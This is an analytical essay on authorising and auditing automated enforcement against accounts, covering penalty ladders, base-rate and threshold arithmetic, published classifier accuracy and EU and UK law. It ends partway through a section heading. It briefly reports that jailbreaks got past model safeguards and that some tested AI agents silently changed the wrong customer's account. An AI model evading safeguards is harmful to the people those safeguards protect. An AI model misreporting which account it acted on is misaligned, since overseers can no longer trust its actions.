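# Authorising and Auditing Automated Enforcement Against Named People and Accounts

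## What automated enforcement against a person involves

Automated enforcement is the use of software to find people or accounts that appear to have broken a rule, and to impose, or help impose, a penalty on them. Social media companies have done this for years. AI developers now do it to their own customers, on a scale that no staff could handle by hand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Governments use related systems to choose whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to stop at a border and, in war, whom to attack.

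An enforcement action takes something from an identified person or account, or imposes something on them, such as a restriction, a ban, a report to the police, a fine or a use of force. Content filtering is different because it blocks one output without acting against the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) separates the two. In what it calls response steering, a classifier (a model trained to spot one kind of violation) detects that a user may be trying to write spam, for example, and the system adds instructions to Claude's prompt or stops the answer. In account enforcement, the company looks at a pattern of violations and warns the user or closes the account.

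The line between filtering requests and enforcing against a person is less clear in practice. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests to an older model, which resembles filtering. But OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also refers to accounts regaining access to the newer model, and a downgrade that stays on an account until its owner acts is a mild enforcement action. Filter hits also accumulate as evidence against the account that produced them.

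Scoring people is different from taking enforcement action against them. A bank may attach a fraud score to every customer, and most of them will never notice. The score is evidence, and the enforcement action happens when a person or program freezes a customer's card because of it.

### An invented case

Joanna Pike is a fictional example, but real people are in her position. She analyses malware at a security firm with thirty employees. Criminals have encrypted the files of a hospital group that is a client of the firm, and Pike has a copy of the program they used. Through the firm's account with an AI developer, she asks a model to help her take the program apart and then rebuild the part that spreads between machines, so that she can test whether the hospital group's new defences catch it. On the third evening, a classifier flags her account for building malware. A flag is an automated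 signal that a person or account may have broken a rule, issued before any decision has been made. Pike has broken no rule, but nobody at the developer knows that, and a criminal might have typed much the same requests.

AI developers warn that their automated safeguards may interrupt legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which describes a scheme that gives vetted security professionals looser restrictions, warns everyone else that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives a similar warning about legitimate research and defensive work. Some users say this has happened to them, though nobody has confirmed their claims. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese business site, covers a security researcher whose account OpenAI disabled in October 2026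 for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher claims only to have reverse-engineered software on a personal machine. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter attributes an account ban to having pasted in job candidates' CVs, which contained phrases like "exploit development".

Legitimate work can involve a real break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* recounts how three researchers at a firm called Hacktron used Claude to get into the ChatGPT accounts of people on OpenAI's community forum. They were after a bug bounty, the payment a company offers outsiders for reporting security flaws. A log of their session would accurately show an attack on real people's accounts.

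The immediate risk to Pike is losing her access and whatever work she kept in the account. The larger risk is to her reputation, because in her trade an accusation of building malware is an accusation of crime, and her employer may not wait to find out whether it is true. Her firm could also lose the tool for all thirty staff in the middle of a job for a hospital.

If Pike is what the flag suggests, the malware would hurt other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used Claude in their operations and took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another of the group's breaches, bulk theft followed first access by only hours. So a developer that takes a week to consider a flag also puts other people's data at risk.

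### From flag to audit

Automated enforcement has eight steps: detection, evidence gathering, decision, approval, execution, notice, appeal and audit. Real systems merge some steps and skip others.

Software does the detection, because there is too much traffic for people to read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

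Software can also do much of the evidence gathering. It can pull up the surrounding conversation, earlier flags and login records, and Anthropic has a technique that condenses many interactions into summaries and then searches those summaries for account-level problems. But software cannot gather evidence that was never in the logs. The most important document in this case, the hospital's letter authorising Pike's work, is in a filing system at her firm.

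The decision settles whether someone broke a rule and which measure should follow. OpenAI says its trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and can dismiss them, escalate them or find a violation. Meta automates more of the process. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, explains in its decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* that Meta gives accounts "strikes" for violations and, at scale, disables accounts that reach a set number.

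Approval is the consent of a second person or body, the approver, before the action takes effect. It is the step most likely to be missing. In the process OpenAI describes, a finding that someone committed a bannable offence leads directly to a ban, without separate approval.

Execution is the mechanical step in which a program revokes the keys and ends the sessions. Notice is the message to the user explaining what happened, under which rule, and how to contest it. An appeal is a fresh review of the case. An audit is a later review of many cases to find out how often the system gets them wrong. It depends on an audit log, the stored record used to reconstruct an action, its grounds and its approval.

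Software may reasonably detect possible violations, collect records, carry out actions that someone has approved, and send notices on its own. It can also draw the sample and count the results for an audit, but a system that grades its own decisions will tend to repeat its mistakes. The same problem arises when an appeal sends a case back through the same automated process, a practice the Oversight Board objects to.

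People disagree about the middle of the chain. One common compromise is the interim measure, a limited and reversible restriction that holds until someone decides the case. For example, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity that has passed a threshold. If the customer has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, and says that it does so after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation, and it mentions no prior review for that case. Pike's firm never set up the identifiers, so thirty people could lose access with fewer stated checks than Pike would get on her own. That seems backwards, although it is understandable if the company cannot tell the users apart.

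### The ladder of severity

| Measure | Example | Can anyone undo it? | Who pays for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The developer emails Pike that her requests seem to break its rules | Yes, if the developer also deletes it from her history | Pike, who may drop legitimate work |
| Rate limit | The developer caps her at ten requests an hour | Yes, at once | Pike, in time |
| Suspension | The developer cuts her off for seven days | Access comes back; a missed deadline does not | Pike, her firm, the hospital |
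| Permanent ban | The developer closes her account and any new one she opens | Only if the developer reverses itself; lost work and contacts may stay lost | Pike, and anyone who relied on the account |
| Referral to police | The developer sends her name and conversations to the police on its own initiative | No; the police have read them | Pike and her household |
| Loss of a benefit or job | Her firm dismisses her, or a welfare agency stops a claimant's payments after a faulty data match | Partly; back pay does not undo an eviction | The worker or claimant, and their family |
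| Arrest | Police detain her at home | Release ends it; the lost days and the suspicion remain | Pike, her family, and victims of whoever did write the malware |
| Lethal force | An army strikes a man whom software linked to a militia | Never | The dead man, his family, bystanders |

The person harmed by an enforcement error is rarely the one who made it. An AI developer that wrongly bans a user such as Pike loses only one subscription, which gives it a reason to tolerate false alarms regardless of how much they harm the people affected.

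The order of the rungs is also only approximate. A police referral that an officer reads and drops may do less damage than a ban on someone who depends on the account for income. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its account case, and many described losing friends and customers and suffering harm to their mental health. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content that they had not posted. Those claims are unverified, but a ban carrying that accusation is plainly more serious than a ban for spam.

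A scale of penalties can also lack intermediate steps. The account in that case belonged to a man who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Before the ban, Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta does not suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules, so the next step was permanent removal. The Board agreed with the ban but wanted an intermediate penalty, such as a period in which the user can read but not post. Meta can also remove an account for a single violation if it is grave enough, as the company judged these threats to be.

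### Accounts and people

When a company bans an account, whether it has acted against the right person depends on a chain of guesses linking the account to an email address, a payment card, a device and the person at the keyboard. Company records cover the first three fairly well. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history among the data that police can demand, but none of that shows who was typing. For example, Pike's login is in her name, but the card is her firm's, and a colleague on the night shift sometimes uses her laptop.

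When an account is stolen, its activity no longer shows what its owner did. In August 2026 Anthropic told some users that malware on their computers had copied their active login sessions and that someone was now using them. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the notice and explains that a stolen session lets the thief in without a password or a second login factor. Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorised. It was right to treat them as victims. These thieves were mostly using up paid usage, but if one of them had written ransomware, the log would have shown a valid session under the owner's name, and the obvious conclusion would have been that the owner did it. In a similar case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used one victim's stolen API key, a credential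 that programs use to reach a model, to attack others for about three weeks.

Companies look for signs that an account has changed hands. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* lists logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and several sessions at once. The original owner can also produce all of these while travelling for work.

The guess can also fail in the other direction, when a company removes an account but the person returns. Anthropic banned accounts tied to research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind them, but the operator came back with new identities, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. This is why OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The policy is sensible,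 but it spreads any matching mistake to more accounts. A shared card or office network could tie Pike's colleagues to her flag. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* provides a review button for this situation, where a member in good standing belongs to an organisation the company has put on hold.

More severe enforcement requires stronger evidence linking an account to a person, because an arrest, for example, requires identifying someone. Evidence good enough to close an account may be far too weak to justify naming its user. Anthropic acted on that difference in its biology cases. It banned the accounts but withheld the researchers' names, saying that it did not assert any intent to harm and that identifying them could put them in danger, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*.

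### Terms for getting it wrong

- A false positive is a person or account that the system flagged or punished although it broke no rule, as with Pike.
- A false negative is a violator whom the system missed, such as a ransomware author whose requests looked harmless one at a time.
- The base rate is the share of all the people or accounts examined that really are violators.
- Precision is the share of flagged or punished cases that really are violations.
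- A threshold is the level of evidence at which a given action follows.

A higher threshold spares more people like Pike but lets through more people who write ransomware. Where violators are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly innocent people. Each of these numbers also depends on whether one counts accounts or people. Suppose a thief runs malware jobs through forty hijacked accounts and the developer bans all forty. Every ban is correct if one counts accounts, but every ban hit an innocent person if one counts owners.

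## How much evidence each action should need

How sure a company should be before it acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability, on everything the company knows, that the person broke the rule. Let C1 be the cost of acting against an innocent person and C2 the cost of missing a violator. A company that acts expects to lose (1 − p) × C1, because 1 − p is the chance that the person is innocent. A company that holds back expects to lose p × C2. Acting is the better bet when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2, which rearranges into the threshold rule:

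act when p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If banning an innocent user is nine times as bad as missing a violator, the probability threshold for a ban is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to assign a dollar value to either mistake.

Gunther, a philosopher of law, derives a judge's threshold for a guilty verdict in a similar way, basing it partly on how severe an undeserved punishment would be. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) add an economic reason for caution. Prison is expensive, and the state pays for it when it convicts an innocent person but not when it acquits a guilty one. They argue that this alone justifies a bias against wrongful convictions, even for someone who thinks the two errors equally unjust.

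If an AI developer counts only its own losses from a wrongful ban, C1 is close to zero, and following the rule would mean banning users on weak evidence. So C1 also has to include what the user and her clients lose, and the legitimate work other people avoid because they have heard about bans like hers.

### Why a short restriction can rest on less

Suppose a developer has three options, with these invented costs:

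| Option | Cost if the person is innocent | Cost if the person is a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Pause the account for a day while staff review it | 1 | 2 |
| Ban permanently | 19 | 0 |

Compared with doing nothing, a pause does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person and prevents 8 units of harm by a violator, so it is worth doing when the probability that the person is a violator is above 1/9, or about 11%. Going from a pause to a ban does another 18 units of harm to an innocent person and prevents only 2 more units of harm by a violator, so it is worth doing only when that probability is above 18/20, or 90%.

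Without the pause, banning someone instead of doing nothing does 19 units of harm if they are innocent and prevents 10 if they are guilty, so the threshold for a ban falls to 19/29, or about 66%. By this arithmetic, a company without a middle option should ban people on weaker evidence than a company that has one. This is a good argument against Meta's lack of a middle step in its penalties for Instagram.

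The 11% figure also depends on the pause being short. At that threshold, eight of every nine people paused are innocent. If the review takes three weeks, the harm to each of them is far above 1, and the company has in effect imposed a long suspension on evidence that justified only a one-day pause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied the model, describes graduated measures. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or restrict the account's access to biology or cyber capabilities. It reserves suspensions and bans for "higher-concern cases". The card does not specify how much evidence any of these measures requires.

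### What a flag proves

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 breaks a serious rule. A very good detector might catch 95% of violators and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 violators and 99,990 of the 99,990,000 innocent account holders. About 8.7% of the 109,490 flagged accounts would belong to violators.

So a flag from this detector falls short of both the 11% needed for a one-day pause in the invented example and the 90% needed for a ban. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of innocent people, but there are ten thousand innocent people for every violator, so most of the people it flags are innocent. Treating a flag as proof would repeat the mistake of welfare agencies that treated a data match as proof of a debt.

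Published precision figures can mislead because precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a scoring formula for spotting attacks on language models that unfold over several messages. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5%. *Peak + Accumulation* presents this precision as evidence that the method is specific enough for production use. But 588 of the test conversations, about 1 in 18, were attacks. If only 1 in 10,000 were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.75%. Its false alarms included role-play and creative writing, which are common among real users.

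A better practice is to recalculate precision for several plausible base rates. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, does this for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, though even 1% is a hundred times the rate in the example above. It also warns that a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts overstates precision in real use.

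Another common approach leaves out the base rate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) summarises its detectors with Youden's J, the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless cases flagged. J is fair for comparing detectors on one test, but dangerous for choosing one to ban people with. The detector in the example has a J of 0.949. A detector that caught 97% of violators and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would score slightly higher, at 0.950, but would flag two million innocent people.

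### How much more evidence it takes

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours guilt or innocence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is a violator, divided by the probability of seeing it if the person is innocent. A flag from the example detector has a ratio of 0.95/0.001, or 950. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an account belongs to a violator therefore rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 10.5, which is the same 8.7% probability calculated earlier.

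A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 10.5, reaching that level takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 (19 × 10.5). This could be one fact that holds for 60% of violators and 0.3% of innocent people, or two facts with a ratio of about 14 each.

A hash match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's result. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. An innocent photograph will almost never have the same hash as a known illegal file, so a match has a very high likelihood ratio as evidence of what the file is. A classifier can only estimate this from the image's appearance, and neither method shows who was using the account.

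The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and systems go wrong by multiplying them when the evidence is not. Suppose a second classifier with the same accuracy is run on the same conversation and also flags it. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's, the precision would rise from 8.7% to 98.9%. But an innocent conversation that one classifier wrongly flagged probably contains something that looks like a violation, such as a working piece of ransomware. If the second classifier flags half of the innocent conversations that the first wrongly flagged, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the precision rises only to about 15%.

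*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses a word list and a moderation classifier to look for users who abuse or coerce chatbots. When only the word list fired, 39.5% of the flags were correct, compared with 35.0% when both fired, so agreement between the two detectors did not make a flag more likely to be correct. This is an extreme case because the detectors were looking for rather different things, but it shows that a second check of the same text can add very little evidence.

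OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, to "decorrelate" the safeguards, as it puts it. That removes one source of shared error, but both safeguards still rely on the same text, and neither has access to a letter in a filing cabinet at Joanna Pike's firm.

Repeated flags have the same weakness. The ten flags on Pike's account over three evenings all have one cause, her job analysing malware, even though they look like a pattern. Average error rates don't show this problem. Suppose 20,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to people in her trade and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them. Those 6,000 false flags would be 6% of all false flags, from 0.02% of the accounts. For someone in that group, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3 rather than 950.

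Additional evidence is useful only if it comes from outside the conversation, such as from payment records, an employer's confirmation or a victim's complaint.

### What AI developers have published about accuracy

Developers publish more about blocking than about banning. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A fast classifier caught 96.0% of conversations about biology (its recall), and 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology (its precision). A slower reasoning model then looked for dangerous help within the flagged conversations. On deliberately difficult examples, it had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so about one in three of its alarms was wrong. OpenAI said it had prioritised recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

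That is a sensible choice for blocking, where a false alarm denies someone one answer, but it would be a poor choice for bans. The same classifiers can feed both, as Anthropic's do. A company that counts flags towards a ban is then reusing evidence whose threshold it chose for a much less severe action. For GPT-5, OpenAI combined automated systems with review by experts in biological threats before a flag led to a ban.

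*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), study filters that protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The first paper found that the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. The second ran a newer version on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The first stage of that version sent about 5.5% of traffic to a closer check, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries.

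A rate of one refusal in 2,000 queries is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many of those refusals were right. If 1 query in 10,000 were dangerous, at most a fifth of the refusals could be right. The rate is also per query, and a person's chance of being refused at least once grows with each query they send. Someone who sends 1,000 queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals fell at random, but in practice they will fall mostly on people like Pike.

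Catching more violators can make each alarm weaker evidence. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's safeguards therefore miss fewer harmful requests, but they are only about 18 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, down from about 66 times for Sol. These ratios are only a rough guide to real users because they come from test questions and include softer refusals by the model itself.

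Recall measured on ordinary violators is also a poor guide to recall on determined ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of safeguard testing, often within hours, though its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and a criminal could not. But a persistent attacker leaves a long record of attempts. In tests of GPT-5, outside red-teamers trying to extract biological weapons information hit a block every four messages on average.

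Independent comparisons show worse results than the companies' own. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general-purpose models instructed to spot misuse did better than products built for the job. Yet Mistral Large, one of the general-purpose models, caught only 64.4% of plainly harmful prompts and flagged 10.6% of harmless ones. In the example above, a 10.6% false-alarm rate would mean flagging more than ten million innocent people.

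For cyber misuse, the accusation against Pike, the companies mostly give qualitative descriptions rather than figures. OpenAI expects its checks on the programming interface to affect "only a small portion of traffic" and says it is still calibrating them. It also warned that Astra's safeguards could pause or stop work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

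OpenAI reports better figures for its access programme for vetted defenders. With the setting it calls Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate rises from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attack exercises. Vetting helps because it gives the developer evidence about a person from outside the conversation, before anything is flagged. It is not a guarantee, because someone can steal a vetted account, a risk that OpenAI's own threat model includes.

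There are no comparable figures for account bans. The Astra card calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" but does not estimate how often it hits legitimate users. Threat reports describe the criminals a company caught, so they cannot show how many innocent people it banned. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (February 2026) explains that its moderation classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or specially trained, but the numbers are in separate data files. Such counts need careful reading, since OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that the company files warnings under "suspension".

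Appeals provide the closest available figure to an error rate. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and about 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans in the same period. The true error rate could be far from either percentage, because many innocent people never appeal and a rejected appeal does not prove guilt. To measure it, someone has to check a random sample of bans afresh.

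### What the law asks for

Courts have long required more evidence for heavier consequences. The percentages below are rough estimates by lawyers and scholars for each standard of proof, and the last column lists the suggested closest match in a company's system.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough figure | Comparable company action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop in the United States | 20–40% | A pause of hours or a day |
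| Balance of probabilities | An ordinary civil claim | Over 50% | A short suspension |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital in the United States | About 75% | A permanent ban, at the least |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90–95% or more | None; only a state can punish a crime |

Referral to the police is hard to compare with the other actions because it starts an investigation that may gather more evidence, and OpenAI has a separate test for it.

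Criminal courts in many countries use the highest standard or something close to it. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite English, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cases, and treat continental law's "intime conviction", the judge's deep personal conviction, as essentially the same standard.

Many legal scholars dislike the percentages, and some of their objections matter for automated systems. One is that a threshold based on a desired ratio of errors does not guarantee that ratio. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Putting that ratio into the threshold rule gives 10/11, or about 91%. But if 1,000 accounts each have a 92% chance of belonging to a violator, a company using that threshold would ban them all, punishing about 80 innocent people and letting no violators escape.

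A deeper worry is that evidence can make guilt probable without concerning anything the person did. Suppose 96 of every 100 accounts opened through a certain relay network belong to extortionists, and Pike opens one while travelling. The probability that she is an extortionist is 96% before she has used the account. It seems wrong to ban her, even though a rule based purely on probability would. One good reason not to ban her is that obeying the rules could not have protected her. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* sets out the wider dispute over whether legal proof is a matter of probability. Some who think it is not say that courts compare stories, and convict only when the prosecution's account is plausible and no innocent account is. The practical lesson for a company, which need not settle that dispute, is to require some evidence of the person's own conduct before imposing any serious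 penalty.

The law also varies its standard of proof less than the threshold rule would. Ross points out that the same criminal standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. That uniformity makes some sense. A graver accusation raises C2, and so lowers the threshold, because missing a real ransomware author is disastrous. But it also does more harm to an innocent person, so C1 should rise too. A company worried about bad publicity will tend to consider only the rise in C2.

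A classifier's score can be treated as a probability only after someone has checked it against real traffic. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the account is a violator only if about 95 of every 100 accounts with that score are violators.

### Can anyone price a wrongful ban?

Some people will reject the first step of the threshold rule because there is no common scale for comparing harm to an analyst's reputation with a hospital losing access to its records. Inventing a scale can make a guess look scientific.

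The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a judgement, written down or not, about how bad each kind of error is. Acting once the probability of a violation reaches t treats a wrongful action as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed violator. A company that bans at 50% treats the two as equally bad. One that bans on the example detector's flag alone, at 8.7%, treats one missed violator as worse than ten innocent people banned. *Constitutional Classifiers* chose the filter thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while, among other limits, adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on ordinary multi-message conversations. That choice implied that catching another jailbreak beyond that point was not worth the extra refusals.

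*Burden of proof*, a law journal article, argues by analogy with medicine. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient considers how bad the disease is, how bad the side effects are and what else might work. Nobody would set the threshold for treatment by declaring it better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to let one healthy patient suffer side effects.

This reply refutes the claim that a company can avoid deciding how much weight to give mistakes. It does not show that the company's weights are fair, or that it may trade one person's loss for other people's safety. A doctor's patient bears both the risk and the benefit of treatment, whereas Pike would bear the harm of a wrongful ban and strangers would get the benefit. This difference is a reason to set fixed minimum requirements alongside the arithmetic, such as no permanent ban without evidence of conduct. Strike policies that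 require "near certainty" work in a similar way.

Managers can also reach the same decision while disagreeing about how bad a wrongful ban is. If one thinks it is five times as bad as missing a violator and another thinks it is twenty times as bad, the first would need to be 83% sure that someone is a violator before banning them, and the second 95% sure. Both would refuse to ban anyone based on a flag with an 8.7% chance of being right.

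### What the case file should establish

Before a serious action, the file should establish who the person is, what they did, which rule it broke, which innocent explanations someone has considered, and how old the data are. Each needs to be strong on its own. In American criminal trials, as Pi and colleagues note, every element of the offence must meet the reasonable-doubt standard, and so must guilt overall. The overall standard matters because doubts about the separate elements add up. A company that is 95% sure of the identity, 95% sure of the conduct and 95% sure that the conduct broke a rule is only 86% sure of the whole case, if the three are independent.

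Software easily gets identity wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 AI agents that look up and change customer accounts. When a customer who could be mistaken for the right one came first in the records, each agent silently changed the wrong account in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations. A complete lookup cut that to at most 2 conversations for 11 of the agents. Pike's file should therefore show who else could have used her login, including the colleague who borrows her laptop at night.

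For conduct, the file should include the actual messages and what the model produced, because a reviewer can't check a score by reading it. ZURB's *Your Ban Button Is Now a Product Decision* reports that a bug in Discord's AI moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over two months for images such as spreadsheets and chessboards. Anyone who looked at the images would have seen the mistake. Pike's messages show her rebuilding a piece of ransomware, so the evidence of her conduct is strong.

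It is weaker on the rule. OpenAI forbids malicious cyber activity, but may also act on work with both good and bad uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Three evenings that go from taking malware apart to rebuilding it could look like escalation, but that is also the normal order of the job. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* found that spelling out a rule's boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms. Specifying whether testing on an isolated network counts as a violation would help both the software and Pike.

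The file needs to record each innocent explanation and the check that ruled it out. The recruiter who blamed his ban on candidates' CVs offered OpenAI his job postings, applicant records and proof that he owned his company's web domain. His story remains unverified, but this is the right kind of evidence because it comes from outside the flagged text. In Pike's case, the file should at least record that the account belongs to a security firm and that someone asked her whether a client had authorised the work.

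Old data can mislead even when they were once correct. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collects bug reports from users of OpenAI's coding tool who believe that ordinary words such as "token" or "scan" triggered a flag, which then stayed on the account during unrelated sessions. These users are guessing, because they cannot see inside the system. Still, a file should date every flag and name the classifier version that raised it, so that a mistake in March does not count against someone in October. Pike's own flags are recent, but one from a colleague's vulnerability scan last spring should not count against her.

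With only the flag, the probability that Pike is a violator is at most 8.7%, and probably lower because she works in a trade that sets off false alarms. Acting at 8.7% makes sense only if missing a violator is at least 10.5 times as bad as acting against an innocent person. That is plausible for a pause of a few hours, with a question to Pike and her firm, because a ransomware crew can steal a great deal in that time, but it is not plausible for a ban. If the firm then produces the hospital's letter, and such a letter is fifty times as likely to come from a real analyst as from a criminal, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Getting no answer overnight is weak evidence, because Pike may be asleep or may need the hospital's permission to reply.

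## Who may authorise an action, and what a machine may not decide alone

The flag on Joanna Pike's account is enough evidence for a pause of a few hours, but someone still needs the authority to impose one. Most companies decide for themselves who has that authority. The law regulates only certain decisions, usually by requiring a human to take part. Some rules require this before the action, and others only after the person affected complains.

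### When a score is already a decision

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

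A company might try to avoid the limits on automated decisions by arguing that its software only produces a score and somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, argued this in case C-634/21. A lender had rejected a loan applicant after getting a poor rating from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that the lender had made the decision.

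The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Here, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have a right to an explanation only from the lender, which could not give one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people without their having to invoke it.

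The ruling could matter to AI developers if they start sharing risk scores. If the developer passed Pike's score to a second company that closed her account because of it, the developer would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. Within a single company there is no third party, and the dispute is over whether the employee who approves the decision has any influence on it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

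Article 22 also applies only to decisions with significant effects. It probably covers a ban that stops Pike from doing her job, but probably not a ban on a day-old account that advertises sunglasses.

A developer's best defence would be to invoke the contract exception and argue that it cannot run a service of this size without automatic bans. European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a company struggles to use this exception if a less intrusive method, such as human review, would do. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions.

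The proposal has not changed Article 22 so far. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote that the first draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's redesign of the article. The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrites the article but keeps the right itself, the three exceptions and the right to human intervention.

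The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament begin only once its members also have a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. On 17 November, an article by Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series still described the GDPR changes as planned.

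The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge that, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Companies may take such decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with tight restrictions only where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

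An AI developer that relies on the contract exception in the EU owes its users nearly the same safeguards as it would in Britain, and in both places the first human review may come after the ban.

California set a stricter rule for dismissal, one of the higher rungs of the ladder, in a September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone. If Pike's firm were in California, it could not let personnel software dismiss her after processing the developer's ban notice. A person would have to take part, though a manager who assumed the developer was right would add very little.

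### Approval before the action

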